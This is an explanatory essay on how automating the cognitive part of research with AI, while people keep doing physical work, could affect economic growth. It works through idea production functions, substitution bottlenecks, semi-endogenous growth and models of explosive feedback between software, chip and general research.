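# Automating Research Without Robots as a Route to Faster Economic Growth

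## What it means to automate research without robots

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) puts American economic growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Most growth theorists attribute steady growth like this to new ideas, meaning better products, designs and methods, which come from the people who look for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could add a very large number of researchers, because anyone with enough computer chips can run many copies of a program that does research. But software alone cannot do physical work, which makes up a good deal of research and nearly all of building and manufacturing. This limit partly determines whether growth would speed up, by how much and for how long. Automating research without robots means having AI do the thinking part of research while people keep doing the physical work of the economy.

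### What AI does and what people still do

When a drug company automates research without robots, AI reads the literature, picks a protein to target, proposes molecules, designs the tests, writes the analysis code and decides what to try next. These are cognitive research tasks, which a person could do at a computer. A technician still pipettes the samples and looks after the mice, and nurses still give the drug to volunteers in a clinical trial. These are physical research tasks, because someone has to handle materials or be present. Workers also still build and run the plant that makes the tablets.

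The scenario excludes general-purpose robots, which could take over most human physical work, from changing a mouse cage to wiring a building. It allows the specialized equipment laboratories already own, such as centrifuges and microscopes. It also allows self-driving laboratories, some of which already exist, where software chooses, runs and analyses experiments on specialized equipment in a closed loop. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes nearly the same division of labour. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that controls lab robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students.

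How much of research counts as cognitive is partly a matter of judgement. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett considered 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They guessed that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, such as writing grant applications. They excluded preparing tissue samples, and also planning and directing studies of disease, although a person can do much of the planning and directing from a desk. Six out of 14 is therefore probably lower than the cognitive share under the scenario's definition.

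AI that did all desk work would also keep the drug company's accounts and write its advertisements, so the company could produce the same tablets with fewer staff even if nobody had a new idea. In practice, AI would probably become able to do research and other desk work at around the same time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including programming and writing. A firm that could rent such a system for research could also rent it for bookkeeping. Restricting AI to research isolates one channel of growth and is not a forecast that AI would be used only for research.

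Automating production as well as research, with robots in the factories, changes the economics more deeply than automating research alone. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, treats the two kinds of automation as separate cases. Once machines can replace people in production, they can build more machines, and the economy can grow just by accumulating them. As long as production needs people, a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add, and lasting growth has to come from better technology.

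Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. They are much less sure about automating research alone. They think it is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate long-run effect, but also more likely to cause more explosive growth. Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. Their research case assumes more automation than the scenario without robots, since machines in their model can replace people in all research, including bench work.

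### Technology, ideas and capital

Total factor productivity (TFP), which economists write as A, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is the usual measure of the level of technology. Capital here means machines, buildings and other equipment that somebody has to produce first. Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and two ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day. If a better dough schedule lets the same bakers and ovens make 1,100, TFP has risen by 10 percent. If the owner instead buys a third oven and also gets 1,100 loaves, output per baker has again risen by 10 percent, but the oven accounts for some or all of the gain. This is capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker.

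TFP and labour productivity can grow at very different rates. Using estimates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Epoch AI puts American TFP growth at around 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and labour productivity growth at around 1.9 percent. Capital deepening accounts for about half of the growth in labour productivity.

The dough schedule also differs from the oven in that every bakery in the world can use it at once without leaving less for the others. Economists call such a thing non-rival. The three-dimensional protein shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold are non-rival too. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, DeepMind's chief executive and a Google colleague (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) recount how the team predicted shapes for all 200 million proteins known to science and put them in a free database. Two biologists on different continents can open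 the same entry at the same time, which they can't do with an electron microscope. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about AI in general, writing that the answer to a query is a packet of information, "not a widget". Non-rivalry is the main reason to think that an hour of AI research might do more for growth than an hour of AI bookkeeping.

The idea production function is the rule that connects research to technology:

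dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. R is research input, the total effective effort of people, AI and equipment, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The parallelization exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more research happens at the same time. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The parameter β measures diminishing returns to research, meaning how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

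If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, doubling R multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so technology grows 41 percent faster. Once A has doubled, the same research input yields half the growth rate, and restoring the old rate takes four times as much research. An economy like this needs more and more research just to keep growing at the same rate, which is why a new and fast-growing supply of researchers would matter so much.

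That supply could be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about AI software and on their figure for the brain's computing power, which is itself an estimate.

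### When one input becomes free

Virtual researchers add to R, which *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models as a large set of tasks. Each task is done by a person or a machine, and progress depends on all of them. (Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones of the opening paragraph.) The effect of AI making some tasks nearly free depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, its users employ σ percent more of it relative to the other.

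Suppose research input depends equally on cognitive work C and physical experiments P, which economists would usually combine like this:

R = [½ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(C × P). If C and P both start at 1, R is also 1. In this example, AI then multiplies the cognitive work while the number of experiments stays the same.

| Cognitive work (C) | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1 | R at σ = 2 |
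|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited amount of thinking can at most double research input, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Experiments are then a bottleneck, meaning an input that limits the total however abundant the others become. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help. At σ = 2, research input keeps growing as thinking increases, because thinking can substitute for experiments.

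The same logic holds with many inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work through the extreme case in which every task but one has infinite output. With σ below 1 and equal weights, total output then equals the output of the remaining task. Charles Jones notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix the computer should invert.

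The value of σ for thinking and experimenting is unsettled, and it could change. Hassabis, in his conversation with Manyika, hopes for a simulated cell so realistic that biologists could explore in software and use the laboratory only to check results. That would make thinking a much better substitute for bench work. But simulations need data before anyone can trust them. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years with very expensive equipment.

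### Who expects research to be the main channel

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. But he also thinks experiments impose a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, and he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year.

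In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He calls it potentially "the ultimate tool for advancing science and medicine" and puts its impact at perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) predicted that new discoveries would build on each other in a virtuous cycle.

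In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects much faster scientific progress and thinks this effect of AGI "may surpass everything else". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall progress and imagines doing a decade of research in a year. He describes robots as a separate loop, in which people would make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way and those robots would then run the supply chain that makes more.

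All three men run companies that sell AI, and their statements are expectations, not results from growth models. Fifty years of progress in biology is also a different quantity from a percentage-point gain in GDP.

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that automating ordinary jobs will add more to growth than automating research, and will largely happen first. But they grant that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They disagree with Amodei, Hassabis and Altman about which channel is largest. Benjamin Jones argues that the gain from automating research depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how tight the bottlenecks are. Charles Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate, but very slowly, because the last tasks stay with human workers, who improve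 slowly.

In 2026 AI does part of the cognitive work of research, but unevenly. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find strong design aids, such as AlphaFold, and subtler tools for generating questions, and they treat human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse. In his conversation with Manyika in the first half of the year, Hassabis said that AI systems did not come up with conjectures worth pursuing and were inconsistent, solving Olympiad problems but failing at elementary mathematics after a small change in the wording. He expected people to supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so, with AI making them perhaps 10 or 100 times more efficient. Such assessments go out of date within months. By July he considered AGI "probably only a few short years away", which still leaves the full scenario in the future.

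### From effort to output

Suppose AI reached that point and was put to work on batteries. Millions of virtual researchers could propose new materials within days. People and specialized machines would then have to make the materials and repeatedly charge and discharge test cells, in some cases for months, and these experiments might not go any faster than they do now. If they produced a better recipe, every battery maker could use it at the same time, because a recipe is an idea, though the next improvement might be harder to find. Output would rise only after firms had invested in building new factories or refitting old ones. How much faster the economy grew, and for how long, would depend on the slowest step between the proposal and the finished battery.

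## Why more research effort should raise growth

If none of those steps held research back, any increase in research input would raise growth by an amount predictable from the idea production function. Economists have argued over two versions of the function. In one, a larger research effort makes the economy grow faster permanently. In the other, it raises the growth rate only temporarily but leaves technology at a higher level.

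### Romer's model and the record that contradicted it

Paul Romer published the permanent version in 1990. His model corresponds to setting λ to 1 and β to 0 in the idea production function. Technology then grows at the rate δ · R, in direct proportion to research input, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. If AI multiplied research input by ten, growth of 1 percent a year would rise permanently to 10 percent. Economists call a permanent change in the growth rate a growth effect.

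Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared this prediction with historical data. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. On Romer's assumptions, TFP growth should have risen about fivefold, but it showed no upward trend. Japan's research staff grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, while its TFP growth fell.

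American growth has been very steady. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. But growth is noisy, which limits this evidence. Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. That range includes a doubling of growth, but nothing close to a fivefold rise.

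Jones found that the number of researchers rose steeply in all four countries he examined (France, Germany, Japan and the United States), so his argument still holds when the countries are counted together to allow for ideas crossing borders. He concluded that β must be above zero. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) contains the full revision of Romer's model.

### What long-run growth depends on

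With β above zero, the growth rate of technology, g, is

g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose research input grows at a steady rate, g_R. The term R^λ then grows at λ · g_R, which pushes g up. Technology meanwhile grows at g, so A^(−β) shrinks at β · g, which pulls g down. If the push is stronger, growth speeds up, and faster growth strengthens the pull. If the pull is stronger, growth slows and the pull weakens. Growth settles where the two are equal, at λ · g_R = β · g, which gives

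g = λ · g_R / β

In this formula, growth depends on how fast the research effort grows, not on its size. Suppose two economies are identical except that one has a million researchers and the other has ten million, and both numbers grow by 1 percent a year. Both economies end up with the same growth rate, but the larger one has better technology. A one-time increase in research therefore has a level effect, meaning that it raises technology permanently but raises growth only temporarily.

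This theory is called semi-endogenous growth because firms and governments choose to do the research that drives growth, but their choices do not set the long-run rate. In the long run the number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population, so in Jones's version of the formula, long-run growth is proportional to population growth. A permanent research subsidy would raise the level of technology but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. AI matters so much in this theory because the number of AI researchers doesn't depend on population growth.

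The formula fits past American growth reasonably well. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), research effort grows by 4.2 percent a year and technology by 1.61 percent, which implies λ/β is about 0.38. This calculation measures the ratio but doesn't test the theory, because it assumes that growth was already on its steady path.

### Three cases

The size of the gain depends on how research input rises. The cases below all set λ to 1 and β to 3.1, and treat growth as continuous. The value of β comes from an estimate for the United States by Bloom and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports in a different notation.

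Suppose TFP was growing by 1 percent a year because research input was growing by 3.1 percent a year. AI then multiplies research input by ten overnight, after which research input again grows by 3.1 percent a year.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.7 times |
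| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 times |
| Long run | 1% | 2.1 times |

Growth rises tenfold at once but loses half of that within four years, because the easier discoveries are made first. Technology ends up 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times higher than it would otherwise have been. At 1 percent a year, the same progress would have taken 74 years, so the economy stays permanently 74 years ahead, although it ends up growing no faster than before.

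If research input grows by 30 percent a year, the formula gives TFP growth of 30 ÷ 3.1, or about 10 percent a year. TFP growth approaches that rate gradually, rising from 1 percent to 3.3 percent after five years, 6.8 percent after ten and 9.5 percent after twenty. By then research input has risen about 400-fold, and it has to keep rising at the same pace. If research input stopped rising, TFP growth would fade as it does in the table.

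Thirty percent is small compared with the recent growth in AI chip capacity. Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on information processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of US GDP, so research effort could expand a great deal before its cost became a serious constraint. Eventually, though, research spending cannot grow faster than output.

**Research paid for out of output.** Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on the chips and electricity that run AI researchers, while production still needs human labour. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more research, and more research improves technology. Whether this loop makes growth accelerate depends on how strong it is.

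If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent directly. The extra output also pays for extra machines, which raise output further. When labour earns two-thirds of income, output eventually rises by 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5 percent, and so does research input. But technology that is 1 percent more advanced also makes further progress 3.1 percent slower. The loop returns 1.5 percent and needs 3.1 percent, so it runs down. Growth is explosive only if

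λ / (β × labour share) > 1

and here the left side is about 0.5. Trammell and Korinek derive an equivalent condition.

The loop still roughly doubles long-run TFP growth, from n/3.1 when research depends on human researchers to n/1.6 when AI researchers are paid for out of output, where n is population growth. Trammell and Korinek get a smaller rise, from about a third of population growth to a half, because they apply the same estimate without the extra boost from capital. The loop also enlarges level effects. If AI made each dollar of research spending ten times as effective, technology would end up about 4.2 times higher, instead of 2.1 times without the loop.

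Doubling the long-run growth rate would still leave growth much slower than it is today. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, better allocation of workers and a growing share of people in research. None of these gains can continue forever. By his calculation, which Almeida and colleagues report, population growth of 1 percent a year would eventually support growth in living standards of only 0.3 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in the past. Doubling that would give 0.6 percent. If the population stopped growing, even automated research could not sustain steady growth at these parameter values.

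Almeida and colleagues were similarly sceptical after simulating three models of AI in research with US data. They found that a growth explosion would need very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. Explosive growth appeared possible only in the very short run, with AI's production of ideas overshooting its long-run growth.

### Automating research task by task

The argument so far has treated AI as simply adding to research input. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models how it would do so. In the model, people make goods using the current technology, and research consists of many tasks, some of them automated. The elasticity of substitution between these tasks is below 1.

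If automation advances once and then stops, machines become abundant as the economy grows and human researchers become the bottleneck. Automation still helps because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With β above zero, this produces a level effect, like the tenfold jump.

If automation continues, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research input grows exponentially. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises effective research input by 10 percent a year. With β at 3.1, TFP would then grow by about 3.2 percent a year. Without robots, this process has to stop when only physical tasks remain, so automation ultimately raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate.

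Aghion and colleagues also consider a world where machines do all research. If β is below 1, growth then becomes explosive, and income would in theory reach infinity on a finite date, which they call a singularity. This threshold matches the condition for research paid for out of output with a labour share of 1, because only labour makes goods in this part of their model. But β is 3.1, far above the threshold. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting evidence that innovation is on average getting harder.

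One of their examples comes close to automating research without robots. They divide all tasks into cognitive and physical ones and suppose that AI improves itself until its cognitive ability is practically unlimited. If production needs physical tasks, this directly raises output surprisingly little. For a large effect, the AI has to do research that makes physical work more productive. Whether the AI could do this is an assumption in their model. They add that natural laws may limit physical productivity, as thermodynamics does for power plants.

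### The feedback loop that broke around 1880

The loop in which output pays for research and research raises output may have a historical precedent. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that a similar loop drove economic growth for most of the last 10,000 years. In Davidson's account, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.

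The loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more AI systems even if families don't have more children.

The theory explains both the long acceleration in growth and the century of steady growth that followed. But estimates of ancient output are much less reliable than modern data, and naively extrapolating the long-run trend gives infinite output by 2047. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find the theory persuasive but still give some weight to accounts of history that give institutions the main role.

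Davidson's loop also assumes AI that can replace people in producing output, not only in research. The old loop worked the same way, because a larger population supplied both farmers and inventors, and only land was fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that land earned a third of income. A 1 percent improvement in technology would then have let the land support about 3 percent more people at the same standard of living, who would have done about 3 percent more research. Keeping growth from slowing takes 3.1 percent, so a slightly lower β would have made growth accelerate. If AI only does research, the same improvement in technology yields only 1.5 percent more research, because the fixed input is now labour, which earns a much larger share of income.

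Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth is that λ/β plus the exponent on capital in production is greater than 1. With λ/β at 0.32 and capital earning a third of income, the sum is about 0.65. If machines could do all the work, the exponent on capital could be as high as 1, making the sum as much as 1.32. So on these estimates, whether growth explodes or only speeds up temporarily depends almost entirely on automating production.

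Davidson calls growth in world output "explosive" if it exceeds 30 percent a year, which is a different test from whether growth keeps accelerating. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. In the expert survey he cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average below 5 percent a year to 2100. Nobody had shown them the longer historical record or asked them about advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence against his argument.

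### What the argument assumes

The calculations treat research input as a single quantity that AI can multiply by any amount. In the battery example, AI increases the amount of thinking but not the number of test cells. If that could at most double research input, as at an elasticity of 0.5, technology would end up 25 percent higher instead of 2.1 times higher.

They also assume that ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.55, the tenfold increase in researchers has the same long-run effect, but growth at first rises only about threefold and the gain takes longer.

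Another assumption is that β is the same in every field and doesn't change when AI does the research. AI could reduce the part of the difficulty that comes from how much people must learn to reach the frontier, but not the part that comes from the easier discoveries having already been made. Some fields, such as software, may also have a much lower β than the economy as a whole. Some rival growth theories explain steady past growth without research getting harder, and they would change the forecast.

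In the formulas, moreover, a discovery raises output immediately, and measured research accounts for all TFP growth. In practice, firms may first have to build new equipment, and some progress comes from experience in production. More research would speed up progress from experience only indirectly, if at all.

Finally, the calculation for research funded from output assumes that labour's share of income stays at two-thirds, which is reasonable only while people keep doing the physical work. If automated research led to robots that could do that work, labour's share could fall. With these values of λ and β, growth would become explosive once that share dropped below about 32 percent.

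## Feedback between software, chip and general research

The loop through output, in which better technology pays for more research, has about half the strength that explosive growth needs, according to a calculation that treated research as a single activity with a β of 3.1. But an AI researcher is a program running on a chip, so research that improves programs or chips also adds to the number of researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a growth model. In that model, growth can become explosive even when AI does only a small part of research.

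### Three fields and two loops

The model divides research into three fields. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so the same chip does more work. Chip research increases the computing power that a dollar buys. General research covers everything else, from battery chemistry to crop breeding, and raises TFP in the rest of the economy.

The amount of AI labour equals software efficiency times computing power per dollar times the money the economy has invested in chips. An increase in any of these gives every field more AI researchers. A better chip runs more copies of the same program, and some of those copies can design the next chip while others write better software. Economists call such benefits from one field to another spillovers, and they form a feedback loop through technology. A second loop runs through output, because higher output pays for more chips.

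AI labour is already growing fast. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

### The condition for explosive growth

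Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip (hardware) research and f_A in general research. β_S, β_H and β_A measure diminishing returns in the three research fields, with λ set to 1. α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share, about two-thirds.

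For example, suppose AI does 20 percent of chip research and the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Research input in that field then rises by 0.2 percent. With β_H at 0.2, this eventually makes chips 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 1 percent, better. Chips that are 1 percent better supply 1 percent more AI labour, which equals the original increase. If they supplied more than 1 percent, each round of the loop would be larger than the one before.

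General research adds less to the feedback. If AI does 20 percent of it, 1 percent more AI labour raises TFP by only 0.2 ÷ 3.1, or 0.06 percent. Extra machines bring the rise in output to about 0.1 percent, which raises spending on chips by the same percentage.

Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for software (β_S), 0.2 for chips (β_H) and 3.1 for general technology (β_A), based on estimates of how much research past progress has taken. With these values, after a doubling in quality, the same research effort improves chips at 87 percent of the old rate, software at 50 percent and general technology at 12 percent.

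| Where AI does the work | Added to the left side if AI does 10% of tasks | Share that reaches the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.10 | 100% |
| Software research | 0.10 | 100% |
| Chip research | 0.50 | 20% |
| General research | 0.05 | None (0.48 at 100%) |

If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold would be only 13 percent. If it did the same share of tasks in software and chip research but none elsewhere, the threshold would be 17 percent. Davidson and colleagues also calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the steady growth rate, so the effect rises steeply as automation nears the threshold.

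### Leaving production to people

Restricting AI to research sets f_Y to zero, which hardly changes the condition. If AI did the same share of all three kinds of research and no production, the threshold would be about 15 percent instead of 13, because chip research supplies most of the total either way.

Below the threshold, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. The table gives the long-run TFP growth implied by the model's logic if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

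| Share of each research field done by AI | Long-run TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 14% | 3.5% |
| Above 15.4% | No steady rate: growth keeps accelerating |

Much of this depends on β_H, the value for chips. If β_H were 0.4, which still means fairly mild diminishing returns, AI would have to do 25 percent of all research instead of 15 percent, or 40 percent of chip research if it did no other research.

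The result that has attracted the most attention comes from a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and get a singularity within six years. The left side of the condition is 1.32 if the other sectors are production, chip research and general research. Without production it is 1.27, still comfortably above the threshold of 1. They call the calibration illustrative, and it ignores bottlenecks. They warn that an economy only just over the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

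### How much of the explosion reaches GDP

The condition determines whether the amount of AI labour explodes, but GDP need not explode too when people do all the production. Suppose AI did a quarter of chip research and nothing else. The condition would hold, since 0.25 ÷ 0.2 is 1.25, and chips would improve at an ever faster rate. GDP would barely change, because AI would be working only on better chips. Without robots, AI can raise GDP in this model only through general research, which has the smallest coefficient in the condition.

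That channel is narrow. At the recent pace, chips and software together would multiply AI labour about tenfold a year, or a million-fold in six years, if the savings in training also applied to running the models. If AI does 5 percent of general research, as in the simulation, a million-fold increase in AI labour doubles the input to that research (1,000,000 to the power 0.05 is 2). This eventually raises TFP by 25 percent and output by 40 percent. If AI also did 5 percent of production, output would end up 2.8 times as high instead of 1.4 times, so leaving production to people removes most of the gain.

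A 40 percent gain is large by ordinary standards, and it assumes that AI does 5 percent of general research, which is a low share. If AI did half, the same million-fold increase would multiply output by about 28. The share of general research that AI can do therefore matters much more for GDP than its place as the weakest term in the condition suggests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the possibility that AI improves fast in a few fields and slowly elsewhere. Halperin is an author of both papers. It separates narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, most plausibly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, like optimizing code. Broad capabilities might lag because the data to train them are missing. Cunningham and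 colleagues add that progress in narrow tasks could eventually spill over into the rest.

Some historical evidence suggests that uneven progress across industries leads to disappointing growth overall. American productivity growth has been poor since the 1970s despite rapid innovation in electronics and information technology. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2020) argue that an industry depends on innovations among its suppliers, so fast progress in a few sectors leaves bottlenecks in the others. In their data, industries whose suppliers' productivity grows unevenly tend to have slower productivity growth themselves. An AI explosion confined to software and chips would be more uneven than anything in those data. However, AI could in principle do research for whichever suppliers had fallen behind, which the chips of the 1980s could not. Without robots, though, it could help only with problems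 that thinking could solve.

### Can AI do a fifth of chip research at a desk?

The 20 percent threshold for chip research looks attainable without robots. Researchers design circuits, lay them out, simulate them and analyse measurements at a computer, but they need clean rooms, machines and technicians to make and inspect test wafers and to build new production tools. The threshold is roughly a share of cost, and desk work probably accounts for more than a fifth of that cost. Erdil and Barnett's count for medical scientists, who also do some of their work at the bench, was well above a fifth too.

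The β of 0.2 might not apply if AI speeds up only the desk part of chip research, because it describes progress from design, materials and manufacturing tools together. The easy gains in design could run out while the manufacturing process improves at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues work through the same problem in software. If the cost of computing is the sum of two equal costs and AI can reduce only one of them, cutting that one to zero would only double efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

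AI that designs better circuits for existing factories would probably bring gains soon, but new ways of printing circuits would probably take longer, because people would have to build the machine and find out why it doesn't work. Progress over decades also requires these new printing methods, and developing them takes more physical work than designing circuits.

Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that there is about a 50 percent chance the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The figure is about 65 percent for the chip technology loop and about 80 percent for a loop in which AI helps to produce more chips. These are judgements, though the piece draws on the mathematics that later became the network model. The chip production loop has the best odds but also depends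 most on factories, which people would still have to build in the scenario without robots.

### The time each round takes

The model treats improvement as continuous, with better chips supplying more researchers at every moment, but a chip has to be designed, made and installed before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop its generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it stays above some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so growth stays finite however large the gain per round.

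One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling must take at least a year because factories need that long, computers are only eight times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles once a year.

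Ord argues that growth can accelerate for a while and then settle at a high constant rate once the feedback loop can't get any shorter. Growth would eventually slow as the technology neared its limits. He puts generation times at seconds for the simple programs that steer an AI model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips. He thinks AI could shorten each of these substantially, but expects each to reach a minimum.

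For chips, the physical steps set much of that minimum. If AI cut all the thinking time from a three-year round and the factory work still took eighteen months, the loop would run at most twice as fast. Only four rounds of chip improvement would then fit into six years, so a singularity in that time would have to come almost entirely from software. Growth could still accelerate with a minimum time per round, but output could not become infinite by a particular date. Davidson and colleagues, however, present such a date as a feature of a simple simulation, not as a forecast.

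### When tasks cannot replace each other

All the thresholds above assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so the condition uses a fixed share for AI in each field, however much AI labour there is. Davidson and colleagues say that this rules out bottlenecks, which they believe are important.

When σ is below 1, further increases in AI labour speed up research less and less, an effect called endogenous dampening. Suppose σ is 0.5 in chip research, AI does 20 percent of the tasks, and each task initially gets the same amount of effort. The chip term in the condition is then 1.0, as before. If AI labour rises tenfold but AI takes over no new tasks, the term falls to 0.12, because AI does its own tasks much faster and chip progress is then limited mainly by the other 80 percent.

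In an extension of the model, Davidson and colleagues let AI gradually take over more tasks, and find that growth can still be explosive if this happens fast enough. How fast depends on σ and on the growth of AI labour. For the term to keep its value, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to grow at (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour relative to human labour. With σ at 0.5, the ratio must double each time AI labour quadruples. If AI does half the tasks today, it has to do two-thirds after one quadrupling, four-fifths after two and eight-ninths after three. The stock of AI computing power has recently been quadrupling every 14 months. At that rate, AI would have to go from doing half the tasks to doing eight-ninths in three and a half years. Better software would shorten that time, and an explosion would keep shortening it.

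Without robots, the ratio must stop rising once only physical tasks remain. The chip and general research terms then shrink towards zero, and the extension no longer helps. With σ at 0.5 and AI doing half of general research, a million-fold rise in AI labour from parity with human labour would increase output by about 40 percent, instead of multiplying it by 28.

Software research is the exception because AI could do all of it, so human tasks would not slow it down. If computing power for experiments doesn't become the new limit, the software term stays at 1/β_S. If β_S is 0.9, the term is 1.11 and software progress accelerates by itself, but if β_S is 1.1, the term is 0.91 and progress fades. Estimates of β_S are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

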